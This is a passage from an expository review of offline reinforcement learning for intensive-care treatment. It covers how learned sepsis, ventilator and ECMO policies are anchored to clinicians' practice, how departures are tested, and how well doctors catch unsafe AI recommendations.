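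The patients' actual average return was 9.90. Two of the three methods estimate a return well above that for the blend in the third row. It makes sense that a program would help most in moderately ill patients, because their treatment varies most between doctors. But both methods rely on the same weights, and the third method, the fitted model, shows no difference between any of the policies.

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepVent, which was trained with CQL to choose a ventilator's settings, including the size of each breath. It compares DeepVent with a double deep Q-network trained on the same MIMIC-III records without the CQL penalty. The network without the penalty often recommended breaths of more than 15 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, when the usual range is 4 to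 8. DeepVent mostly chose 5 to 7.5. The average value estimates of the network without the penalty also exceeded 1, the highest return any patient could have, and by more for patients with unusual measurements. DeepVent's averages stayed below 1, even for these patients. This is good evidence that the penalty prevents the overestimation it was designed to prevent.

The evidence that DeepVent would save lives is much weaker. On a scale where survival to 90 days earns +1 and death −1, Kondrup and colleagues report 0.502 for physicians, 0.572 for a behaviour clone and 0.743 for DeepVent. Ignoring discounting, DeepVent's score would mean cutting deaths from about 25% to 13%. But some of its lead may come from a change of method, because Kondrup and colleagues calculated the physicians' value from actual outcomes and the other two by fitted Q-evaluation. The clone's score suggests this problem,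 since a copy of the physicians should score about the same as they do, perhaps slightly more if it smooths out erratic choices.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, November 2026) applied SPIBB's rule to records of 78 children on ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Each hour, the program could raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls. Its reward was based on both keeping measurements stable and avoiding brain injury.

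| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with staff |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum count of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum count of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum count of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

Raising the minimum count moves the policy from free optimisation towards imitation, as intended. With a minimum of five, the policy keeps about 30% of the unanchored policy's estimated gain. It is unclear whether any of that gain is real, and Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither the estimates nor agreement with staff shows a benefit. The counts also overstate the evidence because they count hours, not children. With 100 groups of similar states and about 80 hours of data per child, one child who stays in the same condition for an afternoon can supply all five observations.

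Pei and colleagues' language-model program, also from November 2026, applies its anchor when it makes a recommendation. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments at random according to its probabilities. A separate network, the critic, estimates each one's value. The program sets aside proposals on which the critic's two internal estimates disagree widely, unless that would leave none, and recommends the best of the rest. The number of proposals, $N$, limits how far the policy can move at each decision:

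$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For eight proposals, the limit on divergence is about 1.2. In the three-treatment example, eight proposals would include C 34% of the time, so a critic that always preferred C could raise C's share from 5% to at most 34%. With four proposals the maximum is 19%, close to the result for $\lambda = 0.1$. But the limit applies to each decision, and the divergences add up over a stay.

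The imitation step, or anchor, did not lower the policy's estimated value in fitted Q-evaluation. The estimate was 0.685 with the anchor and 0.684 when the critic could choose among all 25 treatments. The anchor also kept the policy closer to the treatments doctors had given. Pei and colleagues had to cap 47% of the importance ratios for the anchored program, compared with 92% for the unanchored critic. Even so, the anchored program's effective sample size was only 1.9 of 500 patients. At a second hospital, in Beijing, its estimated gain over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

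A method can also keep a policy so close to clinicians' practice that it cannot improve on it. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reports that implicit Q-learning, a popular method that learns only from recorded treatments, ends up as behaviour cloning on sepsis data. Wanjari's alternative lowers the reward for a recorded decision more the further it is from its nearest neighbours. Its agreement with clinicians fell from 69% to 64%. Wanjari counts this change as active improvement because the program's own Q-values were slightly higher for its choices than for the doctors', but such Q-values are the least reliable evidence available. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, likewise make their ventilator program more cautious in unfamiliar cases, and their reported gain in 90-day survival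 is also estimated from records.

### Common treatments can be misjudged too

Anchors guard against estimates that rest on few patients, but confounding also distorts estimates based on many. In the earlier example, the drug had no effect and its high dose went mostly to severe patients. When severity is missing from the records, the high dose looks harmful, because survival is 84.5% among the 1,100 patients on the low dose and 63.3% among the 900 on the high dose.

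Both doses are common, so BCQ allows both and picks the low one. SPIBB also gives everyone the low dose, because the counts for both doses are far above any practical minimum. A KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the low dose's share from 55% to 91%, and CQL with $\alpha = 0.01$ changes the two doses' values by about a hundredth. If the high dose actually helped severe patients, each of these policies would withhold it from most or all of them.

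Behaviour cloning avoids this mistake because it ignores outcomes, but it can still do worse than the doctors it copies. Suppose half of the patients with identical records need a vasopressor, and doctors can see at the bedside which half. Survival is 90% with the right choice and 60% with the wrong one, so the doctors achieve 90%. A perfect clone gives the drug to half of the patients at random and achieves 75%, even though its KL divergence from the behaviour policy is zero. An anchor built from the records can only match how often doctors choose a treatment, not whom they choose it for.

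### When the clinicians' habit is the problem

An anchored policy also keeps the mistakes that clinicians share. Ren and Liao mention a 2000 trial showing that ventilating patients with acute lung injury with smaller breaths than was traditional reduces deaths. A program anchored to earlier records would have favoured the larger breaths. DeepVent learned from records that begin in 2001, so its safe breath sizes may owe a good deal to doctors who had already read the trial.

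A habit can also be right for some patients and dangerous to copy for others. For example, doctors withdraw vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, and a program that imitates them may learn to reduce treatment as patients get worse. Ren and Liao named this *toxic mimicry* in August 2026. Their imitating program cut treatment as lactate rose, yet by the usual measure it copied the doctors very well. Its squared error in predicting their doses was about an eighth of the other program's.

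The researchers also edited the patient data to lower blood pressure, first alone and then together with a faster heart rate and a higher lactate, which signals worsening shock. The imitating program raised its vasopressor doses about equally in both cases. On newer records from the same hospital, it gave less vasopressor when all three values worsened than when only blood pressure fell. The second program gave more when all three worsened, on both sets of records.

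The comparison doesn't show that anchors cause the problem, because the second program had two anchors of its own, a CQL penalty and a term for copying doctors' doses. Unlike the first, it couldn't see earlier treatments and gave less weight to common ones. Passing the tests shows only that a program responds as guidelines advise, and Ren and Liao tried just two programs, both trained at one hospital. Still, the result undermines the use of closeness to clinicians as a measure of safety, since the program that copied them more closely behaved worse.

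Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, try to copy clinicians selectively. They argue that patients who survive receive some poor decisions and patients who die receive some good ones, so one can't tell from the outcome which decisions to imitate. Their program uses a rule written with clinical guidance to pick out decisions that had an immediate bad effect when a better option was evident. It learns one policy from those decisions and another from the rest, mixes the two to make a mediocre third, and infers a reward that ranks the first policy lowest and the second highest. On 19,711 sepsis records, they estimated mortality 19.6% lower than under the best competing method. The approach can remove a bad habit that clinicians share if the rule covers it. But a rule based on immediate harm will miss delayed harm, such as when a litre of fluid raises blood pressure now and fills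 the lungs two days later.

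## When should a learned policy be allowed to depart from clinicians' practice?

An anchor limits how far a learned policy can move from clinicians' practice, but the mathematics doesn't determine how far it should move. Some researchers would let a policy only refine what clinicians already do. Others would let it choose between treatments when clinicians disagree, or depart from their practice wherever the records suggest a better treatment.

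### Refining practice, settling disagreements or departing freely

In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues favour refining existing practice. The method of Matsson and colleagues does this by choosing among doctors' most common treatments. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, a study of ventilator settings, introduces a filter called "king-knight" that allows only recommendations similar to what physicians did. This position assumes only that records are a poor guide to treatments far from existing practice, not that existing practice is good. The drawback is that a hospital would correct its large mistakes slowly, if at all.

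Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, let a program choose treatment only where clinicians had treated similar patients differently, and had it follow usual care everywhere else. They used 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III in which patients had low blood pressure. The treatment options were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. They trained a model to predict clinicians' choices and used the importance of each measurement in that model to judge how similar two patients were. They then looked for moments when at least 20 similar patients had received each of two or more treatments. This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 kinds of situation, which they call decision regions.

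The restriction makes the policy much easier to evaluate. Effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785 out of about 1,000, and a doctor can read all 19 recommendations in a few minutes. One weakness is that the researchers labelled each visit to a region with everything the patient received during it, so a patient who stayed longer was more likely to count as having received both treatments.

The argument for letting policies depart more freely is that clinicians' practice is often wrong, and anchoring a policy to it preserves the errors. Anchoring would have preserved the large ventilator breaths that doctors used before the 2000 trial. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) raise a version of this objection in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, where they warn against keeping policies close to "possibly suboptimal recorded behavior". The danger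 is real, but the records may not show where clinicians are wrong. It took a randomised trial to establish that smaller breaths save lives, and if nearly every patient had received large breaths, the records would have contained little evidence for small ones.

All three positions apply to departures in general, although the evidence is far better for some departures than for others. It is more useful to ask what has to be true of a particular departure for it to be allowed.

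### Three deaths in 30 patients

Suppose a program recommends a treatment that doctors rarely give to patients like the woman with pneumonia. Under usual care, 18% of such patients die. Of the 30 patients in the records who received the rare treatment, three (10%) died. The 95% confidence interval for that death rate is about 2% to 27%, so the treatment could prevent most of the deaths or increase them by half.

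If the treatment made no difference, there would still be about a 19% chance that three or fewer of the 30 patients died. The algorithm also searches many treatments for the best one. If each of the AI Clinician's 750 states had one rare treatment like this, about 140 of those treatments would look this good by chance.

With 30 deaths in 300 patients, mortality is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 7% to 14%, which excludes 18%. Such a result would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so even a search through 750 states would usually find no chance results this strong. A departure should therefore require both that enough patients have received the treatment and that the estimated gain is larger than its uncertainty after allowing for the search.

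Neither result rules out confounding. Suppose doctors can tell at the bedside which patients have a poor outlook, but the records don't show it. Half of the patients under usual care have a poor outlook, and 30% of them die, compared with 6% of the others, which gives the average of 18%. If doctors give the rare treatment mainly to patients who look well, so that only a sixth of those who get it have a poor outlook, 10% of the treated patients will die even if the treatment does nothing, and the same gap would appear in data from 300,000 patients.

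The E-value for the larger sample is 3.0, compared with 1.46 in the OVISS study of vasopressin. But a hidden factor with risk ratios of about 1.9 would be enough to make the difference statistically insignificant, and a doctor's judgement that a patient is dying could easily have risk ratios that large.

### What else makes a departure reasonable to test

The statistics are only convincing if the records contain clinicians' reasons for choosing the treatment. Zhang and colleagues tried to find those reasons for 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with their program. The progress notes contained plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no rationale for specific actions. Researchers can rarely confirm that a database contains clinicians' reasons, so it is safer to rely on the statistics for decisions that depend mostly on recorded numbers, such as insulin doses.

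When similar patients in the records received different treatments, the reason also needs checking. Either the doctors had different views or the patients differed in a way the database missed. In two of the 19 regions, doctors chose between a vasopressor alone and a vasopressor with fluid, and the program favoured giving both. Many patients in one region had already received a lot of fluid and needed high levels of oxygen, so their doctors may have feared that more fluid would flood the lungs.

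One way to tell whether doctors disagree or their patients differ is to show several doctors the same case. If they choose different treatments, the disagreement is real. Comparing hospitals can also help. When Californian doctors start vasopressin much earlier than doctors in Pittsburgh, as in the OVISS study, local habit is a more likely explanation than a difference in patients. Where experts are divided, neither choice is clearly worse for the patient, so a trial is easier to justify.

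A short delay between treatment and outcome helps because doctors can correct a mistake and researchers can learn from it. But the early result has to matter to the patient. Blood pressure responds quickly but may not track survival, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may give harmful doses of vasopressors. Insulin comes closer to meeting this condition, since low blood sugar is itself dangerous.

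Whether a departure can be reversed depends on its direction. Staff can stop a norepinephrine infusion, or give fluid later to a patient who needs it, but they can't quickly remove three litres that have leaked into the tissues. Even a reversible treatment can do permanent damage if doctors notice the harm too late. Because mistakes usually do less harm when they can be reversed, reversibility can justify testing a departure on weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the departure any more likely to work.

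Agreement with physiology is weak evidence that a treatment policy benefits patients. Physiological arguments supported both earlier vasopressin and less fluid, but neither lowered mortality in the randomised trials. Physiology is more useful for rejecting recommendations. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of Zhang and colleagues' three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have had a poor outcome with any treatment, but algorithms also recommend no treatment by mistake when nearly all the sickest patients receive treatment.

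Trials that found no average difference between treatments make a large benefit from a departure less likely, but they also give some assurance that a change within the range they tested won't do great harm. A program that chooses between moderate and restricted fluid for each patient could therefore be reasonable to test, but there is no such assurance for giving a vasopressor to someone recovering well from heart surgery.

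### Requiring a probable improvement

Some algorithms build a condition for departure into the learning itself. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method in which the user chooses the lowest acceptable performance, such as the clinicians' own, and an acceptable chance of error. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate policy and keeps the rest for a single test. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the reserved patients' weighted outcomes. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the clinicians carry on as before.

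For outcomes between 0 and 1 whose weights are all equal, the strictest version of the bound is

$$\bar X \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar X$ is average survival, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of patients. A looser version uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The next table applies both to the rare treatment with δ = 0.05, supposing that all the patients come from the reserved data. The bound has to reach 82%, the survival under usual care.

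| Patients | Observed survival | Strict lower bound | t-test lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 45% | 80.5% |
| 300 | 90% | 82.4% | 87.1% |

Both versions reject the departure with 30 patients and accept it with 300, though the strict version barely accepts it. Over a whole stay in intensive care, the weights are very unequal, and a few dozen usable patients would almost always produce "No Solution Found", which is a reasonable result for most of the sepsis studies.

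The method worked well in simulations. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict version needed 900 recorded attempts to find an improvement it could guarantee. It needed only 400 when the search stayed close to the starting policy, so an anchor helped here too. A version based on resampling the data needed as few as 50. Thomas and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of accepting a worse policy, and the observed rate was below 0.6% for every version.

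In those tests, the algorithm knew how the recorded actions had been chosen. In a hospital, researchers have to estimate this, and hidden confounding can make the bound wrong by any amount. The guarantee also weakens if a hospital keeps updating the program. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the chance of at least one bad update in $k$ attempts to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 attempts, so it no longer guarantees anything, though the true risk may be lower.

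A single score can also hide a loss on one goal behind a gain on another, as the small rewards in OVISS could. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) give each goal its own constraint. The user sets how much each goal matters, but the new policy must be estimated to do at least as well as clinicians on every goal, in every state. They also limit departures where data are scarce, and have applied the method to fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

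Under their guarantee, the learned policy can still do worse than the clinicians on each goal by up to $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ sets how much departure is permitted. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping this shortfall within 5% of the largest possible value requires an $\epsilon$ of at most 0.0005, which permits hardly any departure where the data are uncertain.

### Leaving the choice open when treatments are nearly equal

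If two treatments have almost the same estimated value, there is little reason for a program to recommend only one. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a *set-valued policy*, which offers every treatment whose estimated value is close enough to the best and lets the doctor choose. The doctor can then consider side effects or the patient's wishes, which a reward for survival does not include.

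The difficulty is that small losses accumulate. If a doctor gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions, the patient would end up with about 40% of it. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate values as if the doctor will always pick the worst treatment on offer:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{a\in\pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

Here $V^*$ is the value under the best policy and $\zeta$ is the permitted loss. The margin is a percentage because a fixed number of points would be a much larger share of a very sick patient's chances than of a healthier patient's.

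They tested the method on 20,940 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. With a margin of 5%, half the states had more than one acceptable treatment, and healthier patients had more options than sicker ones. One doubly robust method estimated the set-valued policy's value at 84.3, compared with 91.6 for the single best policy. Another gave 89.7 and 92.2, respectively. The clinicians' actual average was 73.1.

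Some of the sets made clinical sense, such as those that grouped similar volumes of fluid. But the program also rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that the result is the same either way. An explanation at least as good is that few of the very sick patients went untreated, so the data offer little basis for comparison.

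A hospital could keep the usual treatment whenever it is in such a set, and depart from it only when it is not. This rule would prevent changes that promise only a tiny gain, but not changes based on an inflated estimate. In the example from the discussion of anchors, treatments A, B and C had estimated survival of 80%, 82% and 95%. A margin of 5% below the best estimate puts the cut-off at about 90%, so the set contains only C, whose estimate was the least reliable. If a minimum count first removes C, the cut-off falls to about 78% and the set contains A and B.

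### Learning which treatments to avoid

Fatemi and colleagues argue that patient records are better suited to identifying bad treatments than to finding the best one. A program needs good estimates for all the alternatives to recommend the best treatment, but it can advise against a treatment with only evidence that patients who received it did badly.

They define a *dead end* as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. One network learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting, so its ideal Q-value, $Q_D$, has a direct meaning: $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of death that perfect later care could achieve after treatment $a$. A policy is secure if

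$$\pi(a\mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death even with the best care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for survival, serves as a check on the first.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on sepsis records from MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They raised a red flag when the first network estimated the risk of death at above 25% and the second network's estimate supported this. A day before death, the networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died remained red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

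The networks identify patients who are likely to die, but it is much less certain that the flagged treatments harmed them. In the 4 to 8 hours before a patient's first flag, the estimated values fell and doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the decline, but doctors also give more treatment because a patient is declining. The notes for one flagged patient mention a discussion of comfort care, which would be another reason for treatment and death to be associated.

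Rare treatments cause a different problem. In the earlier example, the two untreated patients happened to survive, so the estimated risk of withholding treatment would be zero and the rule would not limit it. Fatemi and colleagues note that overestimated values lead to missed warnings rather than false ones. That suits a system that advises against treatments and leaves the rest to the doctor, but a missing flag doesn't mean a treatment is safe. They also warn against using the flags alone to deny anyone treatment, since advising a doctor to avoid a drug also means advising them to do something else.

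### Testing the AI Clinician against known hazards

Doctors can also write the limits themselves. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous decisions and counts how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

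| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| MAP of 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal MAP, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, high central venous pressure | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

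The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row wasn't statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. Across all 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices. The original program would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

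When doctors make a "hazardous" decision more than half the time, the definition of hazardous is probably incomplete. Patients whose very low blood pressure went untreated tended to have lower SOFA scores and less lactate, so their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate the low pressure. Festor and colleagues accept that some of the decisions were deliberate, as when doctors raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, and that some patients near the end of life remained in the data.

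The retrained program's better result is also unsurprising, because the researchers trained it on the same definitions they used to test it. More strikingly, it would still have made nearly 19,000 choices that its designers consider dangerous. A filter that checked each patient's measurements before showing a recommendation could block all of these choices.

Avoiding these hazards doesn't show that the policy's other departures are beneficial. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the clinicians' value was 0. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, almost nobody would die under the original policy and half of patients would die under their doctors, which is not believable. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as "necessary but not sufficient".

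### From the records to a randomised trial

A proposed departure should pass cheap tests before expensive ones, and a failure at any stage is a reason to stop. For the rare treatment with 30 deaths in 300 patients, a sensible order would be:

1. Write the departure as a rule that names the patients, the treatment and the usual alternative. Check it against a list of known hazards, and set the required improvement before looking at any new data.
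2. Estimate the effect in patients whom the algorithm didn't use to find the rule. Count patients instead of time blocks, put random and trivial policies through the same analysis, and calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be.
3. Repeat the analysis at other hospitals and in recent years. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a policy can fail even at the hospital that supplied its data if standards of treatment change.
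4. Ask specialists to read the notes of the patients for whom the program predicts the largest gains. Ji and colleagues selected cases this way, by comparing each patient's actual outcome with the average of five simulated ones.
5. Run the program on current patients without showing anyone its advice. Nobody's treatment changes, so this can't reveal a benefit, but it shows whether the measurements arrive in time and how often the program would depart from the doctors.
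6. Try the rule on a small number of patients under close supervision, to look for obvious harm and to learn whether doctors follow it.
7. Randomly assign patients or hospitals to the rule or to usual care.

The first five steps can eliminate a bad rule without exposing any patient to it. Only the last step can remove the hidden differences between patients, so a hospital shouldn't adopt a departure that could affect survival until the departure has passed that step. Nguyen and colleagues consider decision support appropriate given the current evidence, but would require stronger evidence before a program manages fluids without supervision.

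The size of the trial depends on how much of the apparent benefit is real. If the rare treatment lowered mortality from 18% to 10%, a trial of about 580 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If most of the apparent benefit came from confounding and the treatment lowered mortality only to 16%, the trial would need about 11,000 patients for the same chance.

A large trial isn't possible for some treatments. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues cite an international registry that recorded only 2,394 uses of ECMO in children in 2021. They also consider it unethical to test new strategies on children whose lives depend on the current standard of care, although they call for external and prospective validation before any clinical use. When such a trial isn't possible, a program should stay close to existing practice, because nobody could find out whether a larger departure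 had helped.

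## Does a doctor's review make departures safe?

Hardly anyone proposes letting a program treat sepsis on its own. Tan and colleagues, for example, intend theirs to support doctors, who would remain responsible for every decision. The hope is that the program will find better treatments and the doctor will catch its mistakes. This works only if doctors reject most of the harmful departures and accept most of the beneficial ones. Researchers have tested whether doctors reject dangerous advice, but testing whether they accept good departures is much harder, because nobody knows for certain which departures are good.

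### How advice changes what doctors prescribe

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors records of real patients from MIMIC-III and asked what doses of fluid and vasopressor they would prescribe for the next hour. Each doctor saw some patients without help. For others, the screen also showed the doses doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their state. The table gives the average difference, in either direction, from the doses doctors chose without help.

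| What doctors saw | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Different doctors prescribed with and without help, so some of each difference is chance. The figures for other doctors' doses were not statistically significant. The explanation added nothing measurable to the effect of the advice. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely, and neither did those with a better opinion of AI. The study could not show whether the new doses were better.

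Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat four patients. The clinicians saw the program's advice for three of the patients. The researchers picked moments when this advice differed from clinicians' most common choice. Seven participants ignored the advice every time, two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted or rejected all of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing a dose, or delaying one treatment to see whether the other worked.

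Participants chose the program's treatment 42% of the time with advice and 33% without it, while their agreement with the majority of senior doctors fell from 63% to 50%. But of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the senior majority's choice, only six fully matched the program's, and the other 30 were combinations that neither the program nor most senior doctors favoured. Even a sound estimate of the learned policy's value doesn't apply to these combinations.

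### Deliberately unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors catch dangerous recommendations. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, set up a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers had written the advice, which was safe for four patients and recommended an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaky heart valves. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them.

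Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who let the advice through and asked for a second opinion. Doctors also asked for a second opinion in 36% of the safe cases, so counting these requests would raise the 29% too.

At these rates, review would help considerably but would still let some unsafe recommendations through. If one in ten recommendations were unsafe, about 2.6% of those that passed review would be unsafe. If half were unsafe, the figure would be about 19%. Reviewers in practice would probably do worse. The doctors in the experiment had no other patients waiting, and the unsafe doses were extreme, which made them much easier to spot than an unneeded half litre of fluid would be.

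Doctors can also reject a dangerous dose and still move their own dose towards it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the distance between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. After unsafe advice, vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 µg per kg per minute on average, or about 6 µg of norepinephrine per minute for an 80 kg patient. But the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

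In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 of these doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself, not the four explanations beside it. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often. They seem to have rejected the advice because the dose looked wrong, without checking how the program had arrived at it. This kind of review can catch a huge overdose, but not a plausible dose that the program recommends because six patients who received it happened to survive.

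### What agreement with experts can establish

A cheaper test compares a program's advice with doctors' decisions before anyone acts on it. In the *shadow mode* of Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, doctors and the program see the same past patient's history, and each recommends doses. Each doctor gives an average and a variance, which together define a bell curve $p_i$. With $N$ doctors, any dose $a$ then gets two scores:

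$$P(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(a), \qquad C(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_i(a) \ge 0.01\,\big]$$

$P$ is highest for the doses that the doctors would most likely choose. $C$ is the share of doctors who would find the dose acceptable, given their uncertainty. The cut-off of 0.01 is a height on the curve, not a probability, so $C$ also depends on the units of the dose. Li and colleagues tried this with three consultants and ten patient histories, comparing the recorded doses with those from the AI Clinician and a newer program.

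| | Original doctors | AI Clinician | Newer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: average $C$ | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Fluid: unacceptable to all three | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Vasopressor: average $C$ | 70% | 47% | 64% |
| Vasopressor: unacceptable to all three | 3% | 23% | 3% |

The percentages fit about 30 decisions, so 23% would be seven. Even in this tiny sample, the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses stand out. But all three consultants also rejected 13% of the fluid doses that real doctors had given, a higher share than for either program's fluid doses. Those doctors may have made mistakes, or they may have known something that wasn't in the records.

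Shadow mode can identify advice that no expert would consider and show whether the records contain enough information for a sensible decision. It cannot show that a departure helps, because no patient receives the recommended treatment. A program that copied the consultants exactly would score very well without improving care. The newer program scores well partly because its developers kept its policy close to clinicians' practice. Li and colleagues write that advice must be similar enough to seem safe but distinct enough to improve care.

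Running a program on current patients without alerting their doctors, which *Transforming sepsis management* calls silent deployment, can't show a benefit either.

Disagreement is just as ambiguous. Wanjari reports how probable each clinician's action was under the learned policy and interprets a low probability as a sign that the policy rates the action as poor, but a consultant could conclude instead that the policy is at fault.

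### The reviewer's dilemma

A doctor's review can fail because the doctor accepts only familiar advice, which loses the benefit of departures, or because the doctor defers to the program, which leaves the patient unprotected. The 2023 think-aloud study found both kinds of doctor. Eight of the 24 clinicians expected the program to repeat the guidelines, and one objected to a recommendation because "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Another saw a treatment's higher score and concluded, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." Festor and colleagues call a version of this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A program may give better advice than doctors on average but still be wrong in a particular case, and the doctor gets no help telling when it is wrong.

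Suppose half of a program's departures raise a patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points and half lower it by ten. Accepting all of them or rejecting all of them would gain nothing on average. A doctor who stopped 83% of the harmful departures and 29% of the helpful ones, the rates in the simulation, would gain an average of 2.7 percentage points per departure. If the doctor couldn't tell harmful departures from helpful ones, the average gain would be zero, however many they stopped.

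Doctors can often recognise advice that ignores something visible at the bedside. Eleven of the clinicians in the think-aloud study wanted to gather more information there, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart would help. A doctor would also have rejected the AI Clinician's vasopressor for the woman recovering well from heart surgery. But no doctor can see at the bedside whether starting vasopressin earlier improves survival. Many doctors would probably have approved OVISS's advice, and it took a randomised trial to find no benefit from earlier vasopressin.

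### Showing the supporting cases

One response is to give the reviewer better evidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. They tested eight kinds of information, including a patient's unusual features, the risk of death under a given treatment, how often other doctors had chosen that treatment, and a direct recommendation.

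Just mentioning a treatment could change decisions. For one patient with worsening breathing, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw diuretics mentioned on the screen considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Doctors rarely accepted advice that contradicted their own assessment, and did so only after finding a new explanation for the patient's condition. Some doctors abandoned a treatment when they learned that few colleagues had chosen it, so such information can discourage departures much as an anchor does.

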